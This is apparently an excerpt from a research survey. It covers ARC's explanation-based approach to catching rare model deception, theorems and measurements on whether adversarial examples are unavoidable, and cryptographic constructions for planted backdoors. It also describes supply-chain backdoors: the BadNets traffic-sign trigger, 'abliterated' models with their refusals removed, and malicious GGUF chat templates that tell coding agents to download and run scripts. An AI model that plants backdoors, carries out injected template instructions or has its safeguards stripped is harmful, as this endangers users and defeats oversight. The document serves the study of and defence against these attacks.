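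This could reveal misbehaviour that is too rare to appear in tests. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and finding one by testing would take around 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions and their independence could estimate each condition's probability separately, using about three million runs in total.

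The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has so far made the most progress on networks with random weights, for which it has a method that often needs much less computing time than sampling. It has partial results for networks with one very wide random hidden layer and trained output weights, a design similar to Goldwasser and colleagues' random-feature networks. Explaining structure that training creates throughout a network is much harder, and ARC says it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

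*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that the agenda will succeed. Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, finds the no-coincidence principle dubious but somewhat plausible, and is more worried about how to decide which facts need an explanation. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the training data did, and nothing inside the model explains why the data did. If a search for explanations also accepted "the model behaves well when asked to" as a plain fact about the data, it would miss the deception it was meant to find.

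Demanding deeper explanations creates the opposite problem. A model might learn that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning that gravity explains both. A search for the connection could use all its resources rediscovering physics that the model never learned, and never find the reasons for the model's good behaviour.

In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC replied in the comments on Matolcsi's essay that the plan had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system, and to accept unexplained facts only about data from outside it. It would look for the simplest facts about the data that imply the model's performance. "Obama follows Barack" is simple enough to accept, but "this model always behaves well" is too complicated, since it is about as complicated as the model itself. The researcher concedes that this makes the plan more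 ambitious, but argues that it also makes failure easier to recognise.

The plan depends on two assumptions. Christiano thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

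## Whether natural images make adversarial examples unavoidable

The limits on defence described so far depend on a secret, a hard computational problem or random weights, but other theorems depend only on the data. For some distributions of inputs, any classifier that misclassifies a small share of inputs must have an adversarial example close to almost every input, whatever its architecture and however much computing power the defender has. If photographs had such a distribution, no defence could work, even against an attacker who had planted nothing. Measurements by several groups suggest that the standard image benchmarks don't have such a distribution.

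### How a small error region can be close to everything

Let μ be the distribution of inputs. A classifier's error region E is the set of inputs it gets wrong, and its risk is μ(E), the probability that a random input falls in E. Let E_ε be the set of inputs within distance ε of E. An attacker who can move an input by at most ε succeeds if the input is in E_ε, so the adversarial risk is μ(E_ε).

The concentration function h(μ, α, ε) is the smallest probability that the expanded region can have if E itself has a probability of at least α:

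h(μ, α, ε) = inf { μ(E_ε) : μ(E) ≥ α }

The general theorem, due to Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, is that every classifier f satisfies

AdvRisk_ε(f) ≥ h(μ, Risk(f), ε).

With these definitions the proof takes one line, because f's error region is one of the regions that h minimises over. The intrinsic robustness for a given α is the highest robustness that any classifier with a risk of at least α could achieve. It equals 1 − h(μ, α, ε), so the only difficulty in calculating it is finding h.

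A distribution shows concentration of measure when h is close to 1 even though α is small and ε is tiny compared with the inputs. Suppose each input is a list of a million fair coin flips, and a classifier is wrong on 1% of lists. The error region that expands the least consists of the lists with the fewest heads, up to about 498,840. Since 99% of all lists have at most about 501,160 heads, an attacker can move almost any list into this region by changing about 2,300 flips, less than a quarter of a percent of the list. Any other error region of the same probability is at least as easy to reach.

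Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody proved results like this for many standard distributions, including all those with independent coordinates. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can also find the changes in polynomial time for these distributions, so computational hardness wouldn't protect the defender.

The idea that adversarial examples may be unavoidable started with an artificial task. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. One network made no errors on 20 million random points, but a gradient search still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25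 apart. Gilmer and colleagues proved that if any model misclassifies a fixed fraction of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order 1/√n in n dimensions. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the bound is about 0.10.

This bound does not apply to a perfect classifier. A simpler network with quadratic units learned the boundary exactly from 50 million training points and had no adversarial examples. When trained on only a million points, it again made no errors on 20 million random samples, but it had adversarial examples.

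Fawzi and colleagues proved a related theorem in 2018 for images that a smooth function generates from Gaussian random numbers. In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues proved another that applies even to perfect classifiers, provided the data are spread out enough.

### Gaussian data, round and stretched

If the coordinates are independent standard normal numbers and the attacker's distance is the ordinary Euclidean one, the concentration function has an exact formula:

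h = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. The error region that expands the least is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. For α = 0.05, the boundary is 1.645 from the centre. Expanding the region by ε = 1 moves the boundary to 0.645 from the centre and raises the region's probability to 0.26. With ε = 3, the boundary passes the centre and the probability rises to 0.91.

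The number of dimensions n doesn't appear in the formula, but it determines how large a move of 3 is relative to a typical input's length. At the size of the earlier colour photograph, where that length is 388, an attacker could make any classifier with a 5% error rate fail on 91% of inputs by moving each one less than 1% of its length.

The bound is much weaker if the distribution is stretched. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, proved that for a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ,

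h ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/‖Σ^(1/2)‖).

For Euclidean distance, ‖Σ^(1/2)‖ is the standard deviation in the direction where the data vary the most, and the bound is exact. If that standard deviation is 10 instead of 1, a move of 3 counts as only 0.3 standard deviations, and h falls from 0.91 to 0.09. Stretching the data in a single direction is enough to cause this drop, because the errors can then all lie at the far end of that direction.

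Photographs are stretched too: they vary a lot in overall brightness, for instance, and very little in the strength of any particular fine-grained pattern. In *It Is All About Data*, a survey of 77 papers, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) observe that most formal work on data and robustness uses simple synthetic distributions with unrealistic assumptions. The theorem holds for any distribution, so finding out what it implies for photographs requires measuring h for them.

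### Estimating concentration from a sample of images

Nobody knows the probability density of natural images or can search every possible error region. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, therefore counted sample images instead of computing probabilities, and searched only a family of simple regions. A complicated region could fit the sample by weaving between its images, and would then expand much more on new ones.

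Mahloujifar and colleagues mostly studied attackers who can change every pixel value by at most ε, the usual rule in this field. For this case, they used error regions consisting of everything outside a set of T boxes. Their algorithm finds the images with the closest neighbours, groups them into T clusters and draws a box around each cluster. It adjusts the share of images it clusters until the error region contains at least a fraction α of the sample, then counts how many images are within ε of that region. They proved that the value given by the best region of this kind converges to the true h as the number of boxes and the sample grow together, although the algorithm may not find that region.

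Apart from sampling error, h is at most the expanded probability of any region the search finds. The method can therefore show that a robust error region exists, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 (8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255), the search found a region that contained 5.94% of test images before expansion and 18.13% after. An adversarially trained network that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 failed on 52.96% of attacked images. It also made more errors on unaltered images, 12.70%. When Mahloujifar and colleagues repeated the search at that error rate, the expanded region contained 29.21% of images, still far below the network's failure rate under attack. For MNIST digits with changes of up to 0.3, the two figures were much closer, at 8.28% for the expanded region and 10.70% for the network. Concentration seemed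 to explain most of the network's weakness on MNIST but only part of it on CIFAR-10.

### Half-spaces give much lower estimates

Prescott and colleagues replaced the boxes with half-spaces. Half-spaces are the best regions for Gaussian data, and expanding one gives another half-space, so it is easy to count the images inside the expanded region. Their algorithm uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the images vary the most. It tries these directions and modified versions of them, placing each boundary so that a fraction α of the images lies beyond it.

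An error region that is a half-space could be as simple as "the darkest 5% of photographs". If average brightness followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, darkening every pixel by 8/255, or 0.031, would shift photographs by about a fifth of a standard deviation and raise the share in the error region from 5% to about 7.5%. If a classifier's mistakes instead depended on a faint checkerboard pattern, a small change might push almost any photograph into the error region, because photographs differ so little in such a pattern. The value of h reflects the best possible arrangement of mistakes, and training may produce a much worse one.

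Prescott and colleagues compared the two methods on 30,000 samples from a standard Gaussian distribution in 784 dimensions, for which the true value of h is known. With α = 0.05 and ε = 1, h is 25.95%. The half-space method estimated 26.37%, while the box method estimated 89.75%, making the data look far more concentrated than they were.

The estimates for images fell as well. This table shows the percentage of test images in the expanded error region:

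| Dataset | Target error rate | Largest change per pixel | Boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.1 | 3.64 | 1.35 |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.2 | 5.89 | 1.52 |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.24 | 1.75 |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.4 | 9.92 | 1.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2/255 | 8.13 | 5.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 4/255 | 13.66 | 5.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.13 | 6.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 28.83 | 7.34 |

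At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the estimated intrinsic robustness rises from about 82% to above 93%. A classifier with a 5% error rate can't exceed 95%, so concentration lowers the limit by less than two percentage points. The near match on MNIST also disappears. The half-space for changes of up to 0.3 contained 1.25% of test images before expansion and 1.75% after. The error rate of Madry and colleagues' network was similar without an attack, at 1.20%, but rose to 10.70% under attack.

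These results are strong evidence that concentration doesn't explain why classifiers are vulnerable on these datasets. A single robust region is enough to show that concentration doesn't force this vulnerability, so a lower estimate is always better. However, the images are small, with at most 3,072 values each, and the measurements don't cover high-resolution photographs.

### A robust region isn't a classifier

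These estimates are based on a classifier that is wrong on the chosen region and right everywhere else. Building one that fails only on the darkest photographs would require already knowing the correct label for every other photograph, including every slightly altered version of it. Both measurement papers acknowledge that a learning algorithm might never find such a classifier. For some tasks, finding a robust classifier is computationally infeasible even though one exists.

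The concentration function also ignores the labels. If someone relabelled every photograph at random, nobody could learn the task, but h would stay the same. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, show how misleading this can be using data that form two Gaussian clusters, one per category. The error region that expands the least is at the end of one cluster farthest from the other category. Those inputs are the easiest to classify, so any sensible classifier would get them right and make its mistakes near the boundary between the clusters.

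Zhang and Evans therefore consider only error regions containing images that people find ambiguous. They use CIFAR-10H, which records how several people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. An image's label uncertainty is 1, minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If the official label is "cat" and 60% of people say cat, 30% dog and 10% deer, the uncertainty is 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7. Over 80% of the test images have an uncertainty below 0.1. The average uncertainty was between 0.17 and 0.23 for the images that the leading robust models got wrong, and below 0.1 for the whole test set.

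Requiring an average of at least 0.17 lowers the estimated limit from about 90% to about 82% for classifiers with an ordinary error rate of at least 8% and changes of up to 8/255. The best model at the time achieved 66%.

The 82% figure is more realistic than one that ignores labels, but it isn't a proven upper limit. It comes from a greedy search over unions of cubes, and a better search could raise it, as using half-spaces raised the earlier estimate. It also doesn't cover a future classifier whose mistakes are rarer or less ambiguous than those of current models.

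If ambiguity is part of the problem, a classifier should benefit from declining to classify ambiguous images. Zhang and Evans tried this with an existing robust model. Skipping the most ambiguous 2% of images raised the model's accuracy under attack from 59.5% to 60.4%. The maximum possible was 60.7%, which would have required the model to have failed on every skipped image.

### Theorems that cover perfect classifiers

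Shafahi and colleagues' theorem doesn't need the classifier to make any mistakes, so finding a robust error region can't answer it. It applies to images with pixel values between 0 and 1, which are points in a cube with one dimension per value. Suppose the probability density of some category is never higher than U, and the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to that category. A random image from the category is then either misclassified or within a Euclidean distance ε of an adversarial example, with a probability of at least

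1 − U · e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

If the category fills the cube evenly, U is 1 and the bound is already 99.3% at ε = 1. But a category confined to a small part of the cube has a very high density there, which can make the bound useless.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one category has nearly all its probability in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. This is because an image without adversarial examples must lie at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its category, and in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is near its surface. For example, in 1,000 dimensions, the outer layer of thickness 0.01 contains 99.996% of the volume of a ball of radius 1.

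Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated", which is confusing because this property makes robustness possible, whereas concentration of measure makes it harder. "Localised" is a better word. Localisation isn't sufficient for robustness, since two categories could occupy the same small set. If the categories' sets are also far enough apart, a robust classifier exists, although the proof gives no general method for finding it.

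Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, checked whether real images are localised. They enclosed each category of three image collections in the smallest box aligned with its principal components and computed the box's volume. For an average category of vegetable seeds at 96 × 96 pixels, the volume was e^(−2.91n), where n is 27,648, so the density must reach at least about 10^34,900 somewhere. At that density, Shafahi and colleagues' bound stays below zero until the attacker can move an image a distance of about 160, and the longest diagonal of the cube is only 166.

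The volumes are rough estimates. Each seed category had only 300 original images, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made about a hundred altered copies of each image to have enough points for the calculation. Real seeds surely vary more than these images do. But the true volume would have to be thousands of orders of magnitude larger for the bound to be informative for small changes.

Since the theory no longer predicted the outcome, the researchers used 192 trained networks to measure how hard the images were to attack at four resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. Attacks became easier as the resolution increased. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the seed images, an attack that succeeded 90% of the time needed a typical change of about 4 steps out of 255 per pixel value at the lowest resolution and less than 2 at the highest. The Euclidean size of the perturbation rose from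 about 1.7 to 4.6, but enlarging the image and the perturbation together would have raised it to almost 11.

High dimension seems to make networks more vulnerable, even when the theorems meant to explain this don't apply. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks. They couldn't test whether the categories are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist, a test they call generally intractable for real images.

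### The record on CIFAR-10 and its proposed ceilings

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended classifiers with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. In April 2026, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 73.71%, by a model from 2024 that classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. An undefended network on the same list classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, but 0% under attack. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the best listed robust accuracy is 42.66%.

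Measured robustness can only fall as attacks improve. The second-placed CIFAR-10 model scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would have been a record, but an attack adapted to its design reduced the score to 73.10%. The measured robust accuracy of Madry and colleagues' method has fallen from about 47% to 44.04%.

The record model comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula for the loss:

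L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of images, and the other letters are constants, two of which depend on image quality. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains. The fitted formula implies that accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs available in 2024. The record model used a little over 10²¹ operations, and extrapolating across almost nine orders of magnitude is risky. The formula also describes one family of architectures with one training method, so a better method could have a different ceiling.

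Bartoldson and colleagues then compared people with the record model. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the model and recognised about 64% of them on average. If they would also have recognised every image the model got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the images "invalid" because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or had produced a clear picture of something else. For example, people no longer saw a horse in one image labelled "horse".

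The agreement between the two 90% figures is suggestive, but the human figure is less general than it looks, because only three people took part and the attack targeted the network rather than them. Earlier research that Bartoldson and colleagues cite also found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary networks do, so the share of invalid images probably depends on the model under attack.

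Invalid images also explain how the ceiling can be near 90% when intrinsic robustness is above 93%. The concentration theorem uses the true label of the altered image, so if an attack really turns a horse into a bird, "bird" is the correct answer. The benchmark keeps the original label, so the same answer counts as a failure. The two definitions agree only when small changes never alter what an image shows, but changes of 8/255 sometimes do alter it.

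Removing the invalid images raises the record model's accuracy to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%. The human average is high partly because the team kept the images that people had recognised. The model still fails on about a fifth of the images whose objects remain recognisable, and the measured concentration of CIFAR-10 is far too weak to explain these failures.

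## Classification tasks built to be hard to learn robustly

A robust image classifier may exist even if no practical training method can find it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why all known learning algorithms produce classifiers with adversarial examples: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation even with enough data, or researchers haven't found the right algorithm yet. The concentration measurements in the previous section count against the first reason, and so does the fact that people seem to be fairly robust classifiers.

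Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn also give evidence that a shortage of data does not explain why robust learning is hard. Suppose a learner has a list of candidate classifiers that includes a robust one. With unlimited time, the learner can test every candidate on every allowed change to every training example and keep the one that fails least often. As in ordinary learning, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but testing every candidate can take exponential time.

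### Two categories that look alike on average

The main result is a task for which computation is the obstacle to robust learning, at least for one broad class of algorithms. The task uses pairs of distributions that have the same averages but hardly overlap.

In a simple case, category A takes the values −1 and +1 with probability ½ each. Category B takes the value 0 with probability ⅔, and −√3 and +√3 (about ±1.73) with probability ⅙ each. In both categories, the average of x is 0, the average of x² is 1 and the average of x³ is 0, just as in a standard normal distribution. A learner that measures only these averages can't distinguish the categories, even though every value in A is at least 0.73 away from every value in B. The averages of x⁴ differ, but distributions with more points can match the normal distribution on more of these averages, with smaller gaps between the categories.

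Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn blur such distributions slightly and use them along k secret directions in a d-dimensional space. Both categories are normally distributed in all perpendicular directions. As with the pancakes behind the cosine backdoor, the pattern is visible only along the secret directions. Someone who knows these directions can classify robustly, because the small gaps in the k directions add up to a larger distance.

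A statistical query learner, which receives only averages over the data, needs exponentially many queries to separate the categories, even if the answers are exponentially precise. As with parities, each query can detect the pattern for only a tiny fraction of the possible secrets.

So far, the task is hard even without an attacker. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn make ordinary learning easy by adding one coordinate, which is 0 for one category and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier can then get every ordinary input right by reading that coordinate. But an attacker who can move inputs by slightly more than ρ can make that coordinate the same in every input, which leaves the learner with the original hard task.

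The proof doesn't cover algorithms that look at individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour classification, though Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn believe the task is hard for those too. The robust classifier also tolerates only small changes, of slightly less than √(log d), to inputs with a length of about √d. For a million dimensions, ignoring constants, that means changes of less than 4 to inputs with a length of about 1,000.

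### Hiding the categories with a pseudorandom generator

In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018), Bubeck, Lee and colleagues used cryptography to strengthen both parts of the result. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from a truly random one. Suppose one category consists of random 1,000-bit strings, and the other of 1,000-bit strings generated from 500-bit seeds. At most 2⁵⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings can be generated, so nearly every random string differs from every generated string in more than 100 places. A classifier with unlimited time could measure the distance from its input to the nearest generated string, and still be right after an attacker had flipped 50 bits. But no efficient classifier can do noticeably better than guessing, even without an attack.

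The original list missed this possibility, in which a robust classifier exists but nobody can run it. For a robust classifier to run efficiently but be impossible to learn, the generator needs a trapdoor, a secret that lets its holder recognise generated strings. The Blum-Blum-Shub generator's trapdoor is a pair of large primes, p and q, that both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. All arithmetic is modulo N = pq. The seed determines a starting number that is a perfect square modulo N. Each later number is a square root of the one before, always the root that is itself a square. The generator outputs 1 if the number is odd and 0 if it is even.

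With p = 7, q = 11 and a starting number of 4, the next number is 9, because 9² = 81 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77. The numbers after that are 25, 16 and 4 again, so the output is 1, 1, 0, 0. Anyone who knows p and q can compute these square roots quickly, but computing them without p and q is as hard as factoring N.

In the classification task, examples in one category consist of a seed followed by the bits it generates, and examples in the other are random strings of the same length. A classifier with p and q, the prime factors of N, built in can recompute the bits from the seed and check whether they match. A learner with unlimited time could find p and q from about as many examples as there are bits in p and q. An efficient learner does no better than chance, under the standard assumption that nobody can efficiently recognise squares modulo N without knowing its factors.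 Adding a coordinate that reveals the label makes the task easy for a learner that doesn't need to be robust.

Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, noticed a gap in this construction. If an attacker flips a single bit of the seed, the recomputed bits no longer match. The classifier can undo a few flips by trying every combination, but for ten flips in 1,000 bits there are more than 10²³ combinations. This method is therefore efficient only for a constant number of flips, and the classifier that tolerates large changes is inefficient.

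An error-correcting code solves this problem by adding enough redundancy to a message that a receiver can recover it after some of its bits have changed. In one of Degwekar and colleagues' tasks, each example encodes a random string x and one more bit. That bit is F(x) in one category and the opposite of F(x) in the other, where F is a pseudorandom function with a secret key. Someone with the key can decode the example and check the bit, even if an attacker has changed an eighth of the encoded bits. A learner without the key would have to predict F. This version requires only that one-way functions exist.

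Another of their tasks relies on learning with errors (LWE) or a similar problem. In this task, a learner can efficiently learn to generate new examples of both categories but can't learn to classify them robustly. The quality of today's image generators therefore doesn't prove that robust image classification is easy to learn.

### The cryptography that a natural gap would provide

In the other direction, Degwekar and colleagues proved that if some task has an efficient robust classifier that no efficient algorithm can learn, then one-way functions exist.

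Suppose telling cats from dogs were such a task. Someone flips a coin, picks a photograph of a cat for heads or a dog for tails, and alters it using the attack. The robust classifier can still recover the coin flip, so the altered cats and altered dogs are different distributions, but no efficient learner can tell them apart. Cryptographers can build a one-way function from any two distributions that are easy to sample, far apart and computationally indistinguishable. Roughly, the function turns the coin flip and the other random choices into an altered photograph, and inverting it would reveal the coin flip. If the task has certain natural properties, it also gives a weak form of public-key encryption.

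Degwekar and colleagues call this a win-win because people can either learn robust classifiers efficiently or get new cryptography. They would be very surprised if image classification gave rise to even a one-way function, so they suggest, as an optimistic interpretation, that efficient robust learning is possible for natural tasks and nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

This is a reasonable guess, but the theorem supports it less than it seems to. The theorem assumes a single efficient attack that works on every efficiently learned classifier without being adapted to any of them. The usual attacks on image classifiers are adapted, because they follow the gradient of the particular network being attacked. Degwekar and colleagues don't know whether a task that is hard to defend against adapted attacks would also imply cryptography. If it wouldn't, robust image recognition could be infeasible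 to learn and still not yield a one-way function.

Another difficulty is sampling, because a one-way function needs an algorithm that produces the examples, and photographs are produced by cameras instead. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty with a related theorem. Sampling requires access to the learning task, so the usual construction of a pseudorandom generator may not work. The lack of any cryptographic tool extracted from image recognition is therefore only weak evidence that robust recognition is easy to learn.

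### Hardness that protects the classifier

Computational hardness can also work against the attacker. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) start with any classifier that has adversarial examples and change the task so that adversarial examples still exist but are infeasible to find. Each input x comes with a digital signature on x and the key for verifying it. The new classifier answers as before if the signature is valid and reports tampering if it is not.

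An attacker who changes x must forge a signature on the new version, which is infeasible. Replacing the verification key with the attacker's own would avoid the forgery, but an error-correcting code protects the key, so the attacker would have to change too many bits. An attacker with unlimited time could forge the signature by trying every possibility, and because the signature is short, the altered input would still be close to the original. This construction uses signatures to block attackers, unlike Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor, which uses them to give an attacker access.

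Garg and colleagues also built a task in which the classifier must label every input and can't report tampering. Efficient attackers almost never fool the classifier, while attackers with unlimited computing power succeed about half the time. They proved that when inputs are easy to sample, any such gap between efficient and unlimited attackers requires some problems with easily checked solutions to be hard on average.

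The protection comes from authenticating the input, and ordinary photographs carry no signature. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a related practical system that accepts only data from authenticated web sources. A loan applicant then can't submit a doctored bank statement, even if the model that reads the statements has adversarial examples.

For some distributions, such as the coin flips in the previous section, computational hardness can't protect any classifier. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, found a polynomial-time attack for inputs whose n coordinates are independent. The attack changes about √n coordinates and makes any classifier with a constant error rate fail on almost every input. It adapts a method for biasing a series of coin tosses, and it needs only to run the classifier and the true labelling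 rule and to draw random inputs.

This doesn't contradict Garg and colleagues' result, because a signature depends on the rest of the input, so the coordinates aren't independent. Photographs don't have independent coordinates either, since neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Garg and colleagues leave open whether hardness could protect an image classifier. It doesn't protect undefended classifiers, because gradient attacks easily find adversarial examples for them.

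### Whether natural tasks are in the hard class

No evidence so far shows that image recognition, or any other natural task, is infeasible to learn robustly. Images may partly resemble the constructed tasks. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues suggested that images contain features that predict the label well but that small changes can destroy, much like the extra coordinate. However, the constructions also require the rest of the input to be useless to an efficient learner, which isn't true of images. Efficient learners can't do noticeably better than chance under attack on the constructed tasks, while the best model on RobustBench reaches 73.71% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%.

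A milder kind of hardness would fit the data better. If robust recognition were infeasible to learn for a fifth of images and easy for the rest, robust accuracy would stall at around 80%. But nobody has identified such a group, and a better training method might work on the images that models now get wrong.

The long record of failed defences doesn't settle whether learning a robust classifier is infeasible. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that models remain vulnerable even after developers have used large amounts of computing power to make them robust. This could be because the task is infeasible or because nobody has found the right algorithm yet. Human robustness doesn't settle the question either. It suggests that an efficient robust classifier exists, but the brain may have evolved something that works like a secret key, which a network would have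 to learn from scratch.

In the most recent theoretical work, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025), Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss prove that every efficiently learnable classification task has either a defence or a "transferable attack", which is a single attack that fools all defenders. They don't settle which of the two it has. Attackers may submit any input that the defender can't tell from a natural one. The winning side needs roughly the square of its opponents' resources. For example, with circuits of about 10²⁴ logic gates, it could beat any opponent with far fewer than 10¹².

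The proof treats the contest as a game and shows that one side must have a good strategy, but not which side has it for images or how to find it. The example of a task with a transferable attack again relies on cryptography. Each natural input contains its label both unencrypted and encrypted, and the attacker replaces the unencrypted label with a random bit. The encrypted copy still determines the right answer, but no efficient defender can read it.

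Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn say the most important open question about their thesis is whether robust learning is hard for natural distributions. A proof would require a mathematical description of natural images, and they point out that there is no consensus on one.

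## Outsourced training, model hubs and pretrained checkpoints

The risk of a planted backdoor depends on who handled the model before the user received it. A company that trains a network on records it collected itself is at risk only if someone on its own staff is dishonest. A bank that pays an outside firm for a loan classifier is fully exposed. Most developers' risk is somewhere in between, because they scrape training data from the web or start from a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) that someone else has published.

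| Setting | Channels open to an attacker | Relevant theorem | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house training on curated data | None, if staff and tools are honest | None about planted backdoors | Data, code, random numbers and every saved checkpoint |
| In-house training on scraped web data | Poisoned documents | Kaneko's, which excludes backdoors whose rule is too hard to learn | The same, though nobody can read all the data |
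| Fine-tuning a downloaded checkpoint | Poisoned data, training randomness and edited weights, plus malicious code in the files | Goldwasser and colleagues' signature checker and persistence theorem | The publisher's identity, the file's hash, and any difference from a published original |
| Buying a model or training service | The same, all under the seller's control | The signature checker for any classifier, and the random-feature backdoors for networks of that kind | Accuracy on held-out data, and the weights if the seller provides them |

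If a seller keeps the weights and offers only online access, ordinary code on its server could recognise a trigger and change the answer, so the model itself wouldn't need a backdoor.

### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) studied the last two settings. In its outsourcing scenario, the user chooses the architecture and supplies the training data, and the trainer returns the weights. The user accepts the network if it is accurate enough on held-out images.

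One of their networks classified American traffic signs, and its trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. It averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, so a user who tested it on held-out images would have had no reason to reject it. But it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. It also misclassified a real stop sign near the researchers' office after they stuck a Post-it note on it.

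Gu and colleagues didn't try to hide the backdoor from someone inspecting the network. In a related network, they found groups of units that were active only when the trigger was present. They could find these units easily because they already had triggered images to compare with clean ones.

Gu and colleagues also looked at how people obtained pretrained models. The most popular source at the time was the Caffe Model Zoo, which had 39 models. Its download script compared each file with a published hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. But 22 of the linked descriptions listed no hash, and one model's hash didn't match its file. That model's page had 49 stars and 24 comments, but none of the comments mentioned the mismatch. The researchers suspected that the model's author had forgotten to update the hash. They recommended that repositories require digital signatures.

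### Edited models on public hubs

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026, about 80,000 times as many as the Caffe Model Zoo had in 2017. Hasan and Hossain (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* that anyone can upload a fine-tuned language model to a public repository and claim that it is safe.

Many uploads are edited copies of another developer's model. Some editors compress the weights so the model fits on smaller computers. Others "abliterate" the model, which means removing its tendency to refuse requests. Of the 30 trending models on the October page, four had "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names, and two of those had 2.18 million and 1.73 million downloads. Anyone who uses an edited copy has to trust the editor as well as the original developer, and the editor may be an anonymous account.

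### What malicious uploads contained

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, November 2026) reported a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. All five used GGUF, a common file format for running language models on a personal computer. A GGUF file contains the weights and a chat template, a short script that the software applies to every prompt.

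Two of the files had a Windows trojan stored after the end of the weights, and a later update to their templates made the model print a command that would unpack it. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the templates of the other three contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed a certain common phrase. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that Ollama, another distribution service, still offered one of the files, with the same hash as the malicious original.

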